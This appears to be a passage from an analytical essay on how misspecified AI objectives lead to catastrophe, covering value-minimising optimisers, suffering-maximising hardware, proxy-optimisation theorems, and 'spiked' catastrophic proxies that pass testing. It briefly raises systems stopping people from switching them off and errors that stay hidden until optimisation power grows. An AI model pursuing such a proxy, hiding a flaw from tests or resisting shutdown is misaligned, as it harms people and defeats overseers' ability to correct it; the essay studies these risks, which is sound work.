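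This comparison assumes that mass suffering has a value of −1. If its value is set below −1.3, the starting mixture is already worse than extinction, and even the weakest minimiser leaves the world worse off than the strong indifferent system does.

The comparison changes again if neither system can produce mass suffering. Suppose the other four futures start at 25% each. Extinction is now the lowest attainable outcome, so both systems have the same target. At k = 10, expected human value is 0.043 under the minimiser and less than 0.0001 under the indifferent system. The minimiser does less harm here, although both systems have the same k and the same one-point range of scores. Its scores for extinction and a comfortable loss of control differ by only a tenth of a point, so a comfortable loss of control keeps a 24% chance. The indifferent system scores extinction a full point above every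 other future.

Both systems would make extinction certain if they had unlimited power, but with limited power the result depends on how one measures "the same abilities". In this smaller example, the indifferent system moves the distribution by 2 bits and the minimiser moves it by only 0.8. No system can push expected human value lower than a Boltzmann optimiser that has the reversed values and moves the distribution by the same number of bits, because the Boltzmann rule gives the best available trade-off between score and bits. So the argument holds for perfect systems and for imperfect ones that are equally strong in bits, but it can fail for imperfect ones that only share the same k.

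### What the reversal produces

The worst case also depends on which value function the system minimises, so people who agree that a perfect adversary defines the worst case may still imagine quite different futures.

If value is the number of people alive, the adversary kills everyone and prevents any more from being born. It does no more harm than an indifferent system whose goal happens to require human extinction, because no future is worse than extinction on this measure. If digital minds count as people, even a future with trillions of them in agony ranks above an empty world, so the adversary would avoid it.

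Minimising total welfare gives the opposite result. The system would create as many minds as it could and make them suffer as much as possible. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, uses "dolorium" for computing hardware designed to yield the most pain per unit of energy. He expects biological life to generate pain and pleasure at a very low density compared with such hardware, so humans and animals would contribute little to the total. A system minimising total welfare might therefore kill everyone too, and use the energy that kept them alive to run dolorium.

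If the system minimises average welfare, the number of people suffering matters much less. If only minds alive at the time count, a single mind in the worst possible pain, with nobody else alive to raise the average, is as bad as a galaxy full of such minds. If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, past lives dilute the harm. Suppose the roughly 117 billion people born so far have lives worth 1 each on average and the system adds lives worth −10. Adding 11.7 billion such lives brings the average to 0, adding 117 billion brings it to −4.5, and adding 1,170 billion brings it to −9. The system would have to keep adding lives to lower the average further, but each new life would lower it by less.

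It is harder to work out what minimising autonomy would produce, because the word covers several things. The number of self-governing people falls to zero if humanity goes extinct or if everyone survives under complete control. If value is the share of living people who run their own lives, the minimiser has to leave somebody alive to control. Neither measure includes pain, so comfortable captivity would score as low as cruel captivity.

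| What the value function measures | What its minimiser produces | Does greater reach make the result worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people alive | Extinction | Not once everyone is dead and nobody new can be born |
| Total welfare | As much suffering as resources allow, mostly in artificial minds | Yes, with every extra unit of energy |
| Average welfare of those alive | One or more minds in the most intense pain possible | Only if it makes more intense pain possible |
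| Share of living people with autonomy | Survivors under complete control, in comfort or in misery | Not once control is complete |

Other moral views would add rows to the table. Someone who counts only people alive today would fear a system that kept those eight billion people alive and in pain for as long as it could. A system that minimised total welfare would do this only if human bodies turned out to be an efficient way of producing pain.

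### Whether a lowest outcome exists

The premise that some attainable outcome is the lowest can be false. Suppose the attainable outcomes are worth −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, approaching −1 without reaching it. Each has a worse one after it, so none is the lowest. Marklund and colleagues allow for this kind of problem in their model, where an objective may have no best policy even though scores are bounded.

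With a small change, the argument also works when no state has the lowest value of −1, because the minimiser can get as close to −1 as one likes and no system can get below it. Cross and colleagues define an objective as catastrophic if expected human value approaches its greatest lower bound as optimisation power grows without limit, whether or not any state reaches that bound. They require this of every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance. The reversed value function meets this definition whenever human value is bounded.

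If human value has no lower bound, the repair doesn't work. For every system that causes suffering, there could be another that causes twice as much, so no system is the worst possible. A system that perfectly pursues the reversed objective could also end up causing no suffering. Suppose it can spend each year either causing suffering or expanding, and another year of expansion always doubles the suffering it could cause later. By its own objective, waiting one more year is always better than starting now, so if it always follows that reasoning, it never starts.

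Physics probably rules out such cases. If a system has a finite supply of energy and can produce only a finite amount of pain per joule, the total can't exceed the product of the two. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so according to current cosmology only a finite region is reachable from Earth, and its usable energy eventually runs out. This limit is enough to save the argument, but it is still enormous. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts and a human brain uses about 20, so the Sun alone could power roughly 2 × 10^25 brains, or more than 10^15 for every person alive.

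Lexical views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for agony. Even with a finite supply of energy, these views need an ordering with several levels instead of a single scale. A minimiser could still have a lowest outcome to aim for, but the gambles and averages used in the formal models would no longer describe it.

### Whether pain is cheaper than pleasure

For someone who cares about total welfare, how bad the worst case is compared with how good the best case is depends on whether a given amount of energy can produce as much pain as pleasure. Shulman defines H as the units of pleasure per joule in hardware optimised for pleasure, which he calls "hedonium", and D as the units of pain per joule in hardware optimised for pain. His default expectation, based on symmetry, is that H = D.

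Human experience may suggest otherwise, since a deadly injury can hurt far more than any pleasure feels good. Shulman puts this down to evolution. An animal that dies loses all its future offspring, while a single mating gains it relatively little, so natural selection made the pain of injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. Artificial minds designed purely to feel pleasure or pain wouldn't have to follow that pattern.

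In the comments on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so if pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure should be intrinsically harder to create and maintain. He added that stimulating nerves in the body easily causes terrible pain, while neuroscience suggests that pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because this was useful to the animal, and that nobody would need to copy the connection into an artificial mind. Gwern answered that a mind with accurate information and goals about the outside world might still need that world to be orderly to be satisfied. That seems right for such a mind, but it doesn't apply to hardware whose pleasure doesn't depend on its surroundings.

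Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has a definite answer. He compares it with asking whether a joule produces more units of fear or of pride, which has no meaningful answer until someone defines a unit of each. One proposal is to count just-noticeable differences in how good or bad an experience feels, but Knutsson thinks a machine could accumulate many of these without suffering especially severely.

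He adds that H and D don't include the effort of inventing the hardware. Even if they are equal, pain machines might be easier to design than pleasure machines. Hardware that maximises total pain also needn't produce the most intense pain, because many mild pains could add up to more pain per joule. So someone who gives absolute priority to preventing agony might not rank the future a total-welfare minimiser would produce as the worst.

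An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, which argues for prioritising the prevention of suffering, also questions the symmetry between pleasure and suffering. If people mainly act to relieve needs and discomforts, perfect contentment may be the best possible experience, with no more intense pleasure to balance the worst agony. Some Epicureans similarly thought the complete absence of pain was the greatest possible pleasure.

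The disagreement matters when evaluating a system that might turn out to be either a perfect benefactor or a perfect minimiser of total welfare. If both would have the same energy available, H = D corresponds to valuing mass suffering at −1 in the earlier gamble against extinction, and ten times as much pain as pleasure per joule corresponds to valuing it at −10. Neither Shulman's appeal to symmetry nor the objections to it include measurements, and it's hard to see what measurement could settle the matter today.

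### How narrow the target is

Reversing a function that represents human values only changes its sign, so the original and reversed functions contain the same information. A perfect minimiser of human value therefore needs to know as much about what people value as a perfect maximiser does.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study methods that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. Two functions have distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and distance 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Almost all reward functions lie in between and are close to unrelated to the true one, so a full reversal is unusual.

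This is because a reward function can be pictured as a direction in space, once differences that affect no choice are removed, and two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. An environment with 32 states and 4 actions has 96 dimensions (the number of states times one less than the number of actions). On a similarity scale from −1 (full reversal) to 1 (complete agreement), a random direction there has only about one chance in eleven million of scoring −0.5 or lower. Most environments are far larger than this one.

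Skalse and colleagues tried a related measure, with a scale from 0 to 2, on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The reversed reward was farthest from the true one, at 1.71, followed by a random reward at 1.38 and a reward with a second, less important target at 1.26. The estimates were noisy, since a reward equivalent to the true one scored 0.90 instead of 0, but the order was as expected.

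These results suggest that an objective drawn at random is very unlikely to be a full reversal of human values. The objectives of trained systems aren't random, however, because developers give these systems information about human preferences. Once a system has that information, changing a single sign in its objective would make it minimise human value instead of promoting it.

A system can also do terrible harm with much less knowledge than a full reversal requires. In the five-futures example, identifying the worst future takes about 2.3 bits, while specifying the order of all five takes about 6.9. A system that sought only to produce pain would need to know something about pain, but not about friendship, art or freedom. It might not reach the lowest point of the full value function, but it could come close. Identifying the best future also takes only about 2.3 bits, so whether ruin is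 easier to specify than flourishing depends on how many arrangements of the world count as each. Gwern's remark that most physical states are deadly implies that extinction is easy to specify, but it gives less reason to think the same of agony, because the dead cannot suffer.

### Three reference levels and the threshold for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues compare the reversed objective with two other ways of ignoring what people want, measuring all three by the designer's true preferences.

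| Level | What the agent knows about its environment | What it pursues | Typical value in their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary value, V₀ | Nothing | Nothing informed by the designer's preferences | Well above zero |
| Primordial value, V̄ | Enough to choose the best policy for its objective | An objective unrelated to the designer's preferences | Close to zero |
| Value under the reversed reward, V̲ | The same | The designer's preferences with the sign reversed | Far below V̄ |

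V₀ is the best expected value of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The paper calls this level "contemporary" because the untrained robot that falls over leaves the world roughly as it was. V̄ is the best expected value an agent can achieve by competently pursuing an objective chosen without that information. The paper takes it to be close to zero because an agent with an arbitrary objective will usually end up at one of the many outcomes worth about nothing to people.

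The five-futures example can't reproduce this gap. All its futures start out equally likely, so leaving the world alone and maximising a randomly chosen future both give an average of 0.06. The gap appears only if the present world is much better than a typical attainable one and an idle system tends to preserve it. This is plausible for Earth, though someone who thinks the present contains more suffering than happiness might disagree.

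Marklund and colleagues place their safety threshold somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results from the arbitrary objective. The added σ̄/2 allows for luck, since an arbitrary objective will sometimes lead to something people like. They prove that if V̄ isn't negative, the average can't exceed V̄ + σ̄/2 even when every negative result is replaced with zero. An agent therefore can't reach a threshold above that level through luck alone.

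Suppose, for example, that V₀ is 0.5, V̄ is 0.02, σ̄ is 0.04 and V̲ is −0.9. The threshold could then lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.5. If it is 0.3, the inert robot is safe, and both the arbitrary optimiser and the minimiser are catastrophic. Value falls by 0.48 from V₀ to V̄ and by a further 0.92 from V̄ to V̲, so most of the possible harm lies below the value that an arbitrary objective would produce.

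The threshold marks where catastrophe begins, so it can be far above the worst possible outcome. The minimiser's result also falls below it. If the threshold were below V̄, the superintelligent robot with a random goal would qualify as safe, although people would have lost nearly everything they value, even if nobody was suffering.

Marklund and colleagues don't defend the placement at length, but their account of how things go wrong suggests another reason for it. They are concerned with designers who try to convey their preferences but leave out too much, and they argue that specifying a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information. An agent with too little of that information tends to end up near V̄. Reversing human values exactly would also take a more detailed description of them than these designers can give.

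## Objectives that leave out something people value

An objective that leaves out something people value gives the system no reason to attack or protect it. Protecting it usually takes money, energy or effort that could go towards the objective, so a system that optimises strongly enough will stop protecting it. The damage can be nearly as great as a value-minimising system would cause.

### The fragility of value

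Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. Inheriting most of them isn't enough, because value has several dimensions and losing one can ruin the rest. One of his examples is a mind that has nearly every human value except boredom, and spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Another mind seeks the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines a system that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure this is possible.

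Yudkowsky disagrees with people who expect any advanced mind to value novelty because it is useful. He argues that the human need for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of evolution, and that most possible optimisers would explore only enough to find a good option and then repeat the best one they had found.

These futures are worthless rather than horrible, so they fall near extinction (0) and well above mass suffering (−1) on the scale used for the five futures. Whether they are worthless depends on the moral view. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might consider endless repetition of the best possible experience close to ideal, so for that person boredom is not one of the fragile dimensions.

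A reply called *On the fragility of values* argues that the fragility lies in the initial definition of values, and that fully specified values are reasonably robust. Suppose a system maximises the sum of the complete human value function U and an unrelated score W, which can vary by at most one unit. The system would never give up more than one unit of U, because W couldn't rise enough to make up for it. If losing one unit of U matters little, the resulting world is good. Adding something irrelevant to a complete objective may therefore do little harm, but if the objective leaves out something people value, nothing in it counts against losing that thing.

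### Why omitted variables go to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Russell (2014) argues that when an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe a situation, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

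*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, connects the remark to linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. If such a problem has a best solution and the set of allowed solutions has corners, at least one best solution is at a corner. Suppose a factory has ten hours a day to divide between making goods and cleaning the filters that protect a river. If only the goods count, the best plan is to spend all ten hours on production, because any time spent cleaning would leave some goods unmade.

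Russell says only that this "often" happens, and a moderate target seems to give a system less reason to do anything extreme. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that a moderate target may not help. Suppose a system has to make 100 widgets and its penalty is the square of the amount by which it misses. If random events make output 90 or 110 with equal probability, the average is exactly right but the expected penalty is still 100. To reduce the penalty, the system has to make the world more predictable. While still making an ordinary number of widgets, it could push the variation in that number to an extreme by building spare capacity, taking control of its supply chains or removing people who might get in the way.

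### A theorem about ignored features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this worry into a theorem. Their model has four parts:

- A state of the world is a list of L features (they call them attributes). Each is a number, and people always prefer more of it.
- Each feature has a lower bound, below which it can't fall.
- A cost function C, which rises with every feature, sets a budget. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0.
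- Human value U depends on all L features. The proxy depends on fewer than L and rises with each one it includes.

The model assumes only that the system eventually raises the proxy to its highest feasible level, or without limit if there is no highest level. It does not specify how the system changes the world.

If the world settles into a final state, every feature that the proxy ignores is at its lower bound. If an ignored feature were still above its bound, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise a feature that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the world would not yet have been at the proxy's maximum.

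Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Human value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure.

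For example, suppose no feature can fall below 0, and the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If it shifts resources evenly, it passes through the best possible state, in which all four features are at 5 and the total is 20. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 and diversity and well-being reach 0. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

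A feature at its lower bound isn't always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when human value must end up arbitrarily low. They show that for any level of value u, however terrible, a low enough bound on an ignored feature guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually brings human value down to u or below. This guarantee holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, whatever u is. A compact set here includes its own boundary and doesn't go on for ever in any direction. Loosely, the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Strong enough diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources spent on a feature adds less value and eventually almost none, can satisfy it.

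### Neth's example and his two objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) examines the model in a world with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Human value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Human value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features equal log₂ 10, or about 3.32. If beauty is hard to measure and the system maximises x alone, it ends with y at 0 and x at log₂ 19, so human value is about 4.25.

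Whether this is harmful depends on where the world began. From (3, 3), worth 6, the system causes a loss of 1.75. From (2, 2), worth 4, it produces a gain of 0.25. It can raise the total to 6 by increasing x to 4 while y stays at 2, but it then gives up both units of y to increase x by another 0.25.

The example satisfies the compactness condition, but people who start at (2, 2) end up better off. Neth therefore objects that the condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough. In the example, changing the bound on y can change whether people end up worse off.

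| Lower bound of y | x at the proxy's maximum | Human value there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

From the top row to the bottom, x rises by less than 0.08 while human value falls by about 100. When y's bound is −100 and x's is still 0, a system designed to minimise human value would bring it to −100. The system designed only to increase x brings human value to within 4.32 of that.

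Neth also considers the condition too strong, because it excludes every value function that has a lower limit. If nothing can be worth less than 0, all states that meet the resource constraint are worth at least 0. The condition ignores the features' lower bounds, so the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But a proxy can fail just as badly when value has a lower limit. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps every total to a value between 0 and 1 and keeps the states in the same order. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and the system still goes to the corner.

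### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

One of Neth's two other conditions, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one ignored feature is above its lower bound in every feasible state with the highest human value. A system that maximises the proxy pushes every ignored feature to its lower bound, so under Minimal Balance it never reaches any of those states.

Leaving something people value out of an objective is sometimes harmless. Suppose human value is x + 2y, where x and y can't be negative and can't sum to more than 5, and a system maximises only the proxy y. Once the sum reaches 5, each extra unit of y displaces one unit of x but is worth twice as much, so the best outcome is x = 0 and y = 5. Maximising y alone leads to the same outcome.

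The Actual Balance condition compares the result with the present instead of the ideal. It requires that some ignored feature starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the starting state. If both hold, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In Neth's example, the condition holds when the starting state is (3, 3), because no feasible state with y at 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when the starting state is (2, 2).

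Neither condition needs a numerical scale for value. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states, so the choice of zero point doesn't matter. For the same reason, neither can measure the size of a loss. For example, the same fall from (3, 3) to the corner is 1.75 on the original scale and about 0.012 on the squeezed one.

Actual Balance stipulates that the world would be worse with the feature at its minimum, which is close to assuming what it is meant to prove. The theorem adds that the system will drive the feature to that minimum. People who disagree about a proxy therefore have to argue about particular features. Few would deny that the world would be worse with no survivors or with unlimited agony, but the case is weaker for the number of cats, which Cross and colleagues list as a possible attribute. The results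 also concern only the long run, so a proxy might help people for years before it harms them.

### Protecting what the proxy ignores

If the system could hold every ignored feature constant, a suitably chosen proxy would rise only when human value did. In Neth's example, holding y at 2 would raise human value from 4 to 6 and keep it there. But designers often leave features out because they can't list or measure them, and features that can't be measured are hard to hold constant.

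Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. If people plan for the worst route the system could take, their best choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing, because it might destroy an enormous amount of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. If the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can do better by repeatedly choosing a proxy made up of the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use.

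Neth replies that this requires people to measure every feature, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping the system when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only that people notice a decline, but the harm may appear late or have other causes, and the system must not stop people from switching it off.

### Including everything but weighing it wrongly

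Including everything people value in an objective is not enough if the objective weighs those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues study "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute people care about but may trade one for another at the wrong rate. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. Some tradeoff proxy ranks serving as many meals as possible, with satisfaction sacrificed completely, above every other option, even though the proxy always treats more satisfaction as an improvement.

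The general result uses what economists call the Pareto frontier, the states from which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. A tradeoff proxy always reaches its maximum on this frontier, since anywhere else the system could still increase one attribute without reducing the others. Cross and colleagues prove that, for a bounded set of feasible states, unlimited optimisation of some tradeoff proxy brings expected human value to a level η or below if and only if the frontier includes a state worth η or less.

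In Neth's world, no tradeoff proxy can bring human value below 4.25, because the frontier is the curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0) and value is lowest at its two ends. A proxy that counts x twice as much as y leads to about (3.74, 2.74), which is worth 6.47 instead of the maximum 6.64. The system gives up y entirely only if the proxy counts x at least 19 times as much. If y could fall to −10, a system that ignored y would push it that low, but one that included y would do so only if x counted more than 20,000 times as much.

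This protection exists because the frontier is curved, so each further unit of x means giving up more y than the last. If the frontier is straight, the system goes all the way to whichever end its weights favour. Cross and colleagues mention a case where human value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. If a and b can't be negative and add up to at most 5, the system chooses five units of b, which are worth 5 in human value, although five units of a would be worth 10.

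A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues find this possible but "not terribly natural". The worst state can't be on the frontier if people could always make things worse by wasting a little of something. Their theorem shows that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. The same limit applies to their results on objectives that misjudge only a small share of states.

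### How far the omitted feature can fall

How bad the outcome can be depends largely on how low the omitted feature can fall. If an objective leaves out human survival, the worst result is extinction, valued at 0 in the five-futures example, because the number of people cannot fall below zero. Whether real systems would have reason to go that far needs a separate argument. If the objective includes survival and comfort but leaves out autonomy, the worst result is a comfortable loss of control, valued at 0.1. If it requires living minds but leaves out their welfare, the result can be worse than extinction, because welfare can fall far below the point where a life is worth living.

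An objective that includes more of what people value can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources and can sustain two kinds of life. Each life worth 1 takes 10 units, and each life worth −1 takes 1 unit.

| What the objective counts | What the system sustains | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10 people with good lives | 10 |
| A product that needs the same resources | Nobody | 0 |
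| The number of people alive | 100 people in misery | −100 |

A designer who replaced the second objective with the third to prevent extinction would make things much worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's full model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people always want more of each feature, and here more people means more misery. But Neth points out that the theorem that features left out of the proxy end at their lower bounds requires only that the proxy rises with the features it counts.

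The theorem also assumes that every improvement uses resources. This is plausible for people who already exist, since feeding them and relieving their pain both use resources. It is less plausible for suffering as a whole, because creating new minds in agony uses resources too. A system that ignores suffering may still produce a lot of it as a by-product, as in incidental s-risks. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world emits a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Leaving suffering out of an objective leads to the very worst futures only if creating miserable minds is a resource-efficient way to get something the objective counts.

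## Objectives that are almost right

An objective can include everything people value, weigh it all correctly and still be wrong about a few states of the world. Whether a small error in the objective causes only a small loss depends on how one measures the error.

If the objective differs from the human value function by at most ε at every state, a system that maximises it ends up within 2ε of the best outcome. In the worst case, the objective scores the best state ε too low and the state the system chooses ε too high. In the five-futures example, flourishing and mass suffering are 2 points apart, so an objective that ranked mass suffering higher would have to be wrong by more than 1 point about at least one of them.

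Slightly wrong weights are usually a mild error. Suppose human value is 1.01a + b, the system's objective is a + 1.01b, and a and b can't be negative or add up to more than 5. The system chooses b = 5, which gives people a value of 5 when they could have had 5.05.

However, developers can't check an objective at every state. Cross (2026), in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, agrees that a tight enough limit on the error at every state would exclude the worst proxies. But Cross considers such a limit infeasible to guarantee, because a change in one small region can drastically alter the largest error. Developers can test a sample of states to estimate how often the objective is wrong, but not how wrong it is about the states they missed.

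### Catastrophic proxies

A catastrophic proxy, optimised without limit, drives expected human value to its lowest possible level. Cross and colleagues also define a graded form. Take any level η (the Greek letter eta) that is no lower than the worst human value and below the best. A proxy is η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance,

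lim sup E[f(x)] ≤ η as k → ∞

Here f is the human value function and k is optimisation power. The "lim sup" allows expected value to fluctuate, provided any rises above η shrink towards zero as k grows. In the five-futures example, the indifferent system's objective is 0-catastrophic, because the future it scores highest is extinction, which is worth 0. The value-minimising system's objective is −1-catastrophic, the worst level possible in the example.

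This definition is strict because it requires every optimiser to produce the bad result. If an objective gives its highest score to both the best state and the worst one, some optimisers will choose the best, so the objective doesn't qualify even though other optimisers would cause a disaster.

### One wrong state in four

Cross and colleagues begin with a world that has finitely many states, each scored from 0 to 1. A training process guarantees that the agent's objective differs from the human value function on at most a fraction β of the states. In their example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. Each switch either lets a train go straight or makes it turn. A turn causes delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

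| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's scores match human values for three of the four states, but it scores the crash highest. With unlimited power, it makes the crash certain. A guarantee that allows errors on a quarter of the states therefore can't rule out the worst result. If the error had instead raised the score of "only train 1 turns", the objective would have been 0.4-catastrophic, and people would have lost 0.5 compared with the best option.

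Under the general theorem, if people consider no state perfect (a score of 1) and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Below that limit, a single error disqualifies an objective, so only the human value function itself passes. As the number of states grows, the limit soon becomes too strict to meet in practice. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can be catastrophic.

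Perfect states, those valued at 1, give some protection because no score can exceed 1. If people valued "both go straight on" at 1, an objective that also scored the crash 1 would only create a tie, so a catastrophic proxy would have to lower the good state's score too. For value functions with at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least (number of perfect states + 1) divided by the number of states. If 100 of 1,024 states were perfect, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about at least 101 states, or nearly 10%.

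Smaller errors can do great harm without meeting the strict definition. If an objective gives the best state and the crash the same score, a Boltzmann optimiser that started with equal chances for both would cause the crash half the time.

### A spike at the worst state

The second theorem covers worlds that vary continuously. Each state is described by a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The human value function and the agent's objective are both continuous, and both reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The guarantee now includes a tolerance, α. If testers draw a state from their test distribution, the probability that the objective is wrong by more than α is less than β.

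Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy passes this test however small α and β are, and whatever people value. They construct it from the human value function in four steps:

1. Trim the top and bottom of the function slightly, so that no state scores exactly 0 or 1. If the trimming is smaller than α, the test ignores it.
2. Find a state b that people value at 0, and add a spike there that rises to 1.
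3. Add a second spike at another state that falls to 0, so that the objective still covers the full range.
4. Make both spikes so thin that the chance of drawing a test state inside either of them is less than β.

The finished objective passes the test and scores highest only at b. As optimisation power grows, the system concentrates probability more tightly around b. Human value is continuous and equals 0 at b, so it is close to 0 nearby, and expected human value approaches 0.

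Tests can miss a spike even if it isn't very narrow. In a world with ten dimensions, a spike with a radius of 0.1 fills only about one four-billionth of the space. A million tests at random points would have a more than 99.9% chance of missing it.

The proof requires a test distribution that spreads its probability over the states instead of putting it all on one point. But for every η above 0, some η-catastrophic proxy would pass even if people had a single worst state and testers checked only that state. The proxy could not score that state far too high, but its spike could be right beside it, where human value is almost as low.

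### A third system among the five futures

The five-futures example can show how quickly such an error takes effect. A third Boltzmann optimiser shares human values except that it scores mass suffering at 1.1 instead of −1. Each future again starts with a 20% chance.

| Future | Human value | System's score | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 1 | 30.0% | 26.9% | 0.005% |
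| Ordinary survival | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.5% | 0.009% | under 0.001% |
| Comfortable loss of control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.2% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 11.1% | 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Mass suffering | −1 | 1.1 | 33.2% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| **Expected human value** | | | **0.008** | **−0.46** | **nearly −1** |

Expected human value starts at 0.06 and falls to about 0.008 at k = 1, −0.46 at k = 10 and −1 in the limit. The value-minimising system reaches the same limit, although it reverses people's whole ranking of futures and the third system is wrong about only one. Under unlimited optimisation, a rare error leads to the same outcome as full opposition whenever the error ranks the worst state highest.

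At any limited power, the third system does less harm than the minimiser. The minimiser brings expected value down to −0.36 at k = 1 and nearly to −1 at k = 10. The third system needs about ten times as much power to make mass suffering equally certain, because its two highest scores are 0.1 apart and the minimiser's are 1 point apart.

The size of the error matters only if it changes which future the system ranks highest. If the system scored mass suffering at 0.9, it would be wrong by 1.9 points, but flourishing would still rank highest and unlimited power would make it certain. With a score of 1.1, the error would grow only to 2.1 points, but mass suffering would rank highest and become certain instead.

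Giving mass suffering a one-in-five chance at the start also makes the error visible early. If it instead starts at one in a million and the other four futures share the rest equally, expected human value rises from 0.325 at k = 0 to more than 0.999 at k = 10. It is still 0.84 at k = 100 but falls to −0.86 by k = 150. Anyone who watched this system only up to k = 50 would have seen a near-perfect record, with mass suffering less likely than one in a thousand.

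### Whether training would find such an objective

Neither these results nor the theorem on tradeoff proxies shows that training is likely to produce such an objective. Cross and colleagues call the spiked objective in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would serve people well.

The spike's position also matters. If a random error raised one of the four lesser futures to a score of 1.1, strong optimisation would lead to ordinary survival, comfortable loss of control, extinction or mass suffering with equal probability. In a larger world, the worst states might be a tiny fraction of the total. If most outcomes are worth about nothing to people, as Marklund and colleagues suppose, a misplaced spike would usually lead to a worthless world. Only a spike close to the worst states gives the same result as a minimiser, although some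 mistakes, such as a reversed sign, could make that position more likely.

Estimating how probable a catastrophic proxy is requires a probability for each objective that training might produce. An obvious candidate is a simplicity prior, which assigns a lower probability to an objective if the shortest computer program describing it is longer. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The spiked objective might need a thousand more bits than the human value function on one machine, which would make it 2^1000 times less likely, but only one bit on a machine with that objective built in as a command.

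Cross and colleagues therefore conclude that a simplicity prior can give a function an arbitrarily high or low probability, unless researchers first establish which machine matches a real training process. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* proposes finding a machine that favours the same functions as an actual learning algorithm, which would make the question empirical.

### Faces

Experience with machine learning gives some reason to think that its errors are milder. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that Yudkowsky's examples, such as a mind without boredom, show only that value is lost when one of its parts is completely removed. They reveal little about smaller errors, which she thinks are the relevant kind when developers train a system on a lot of data.

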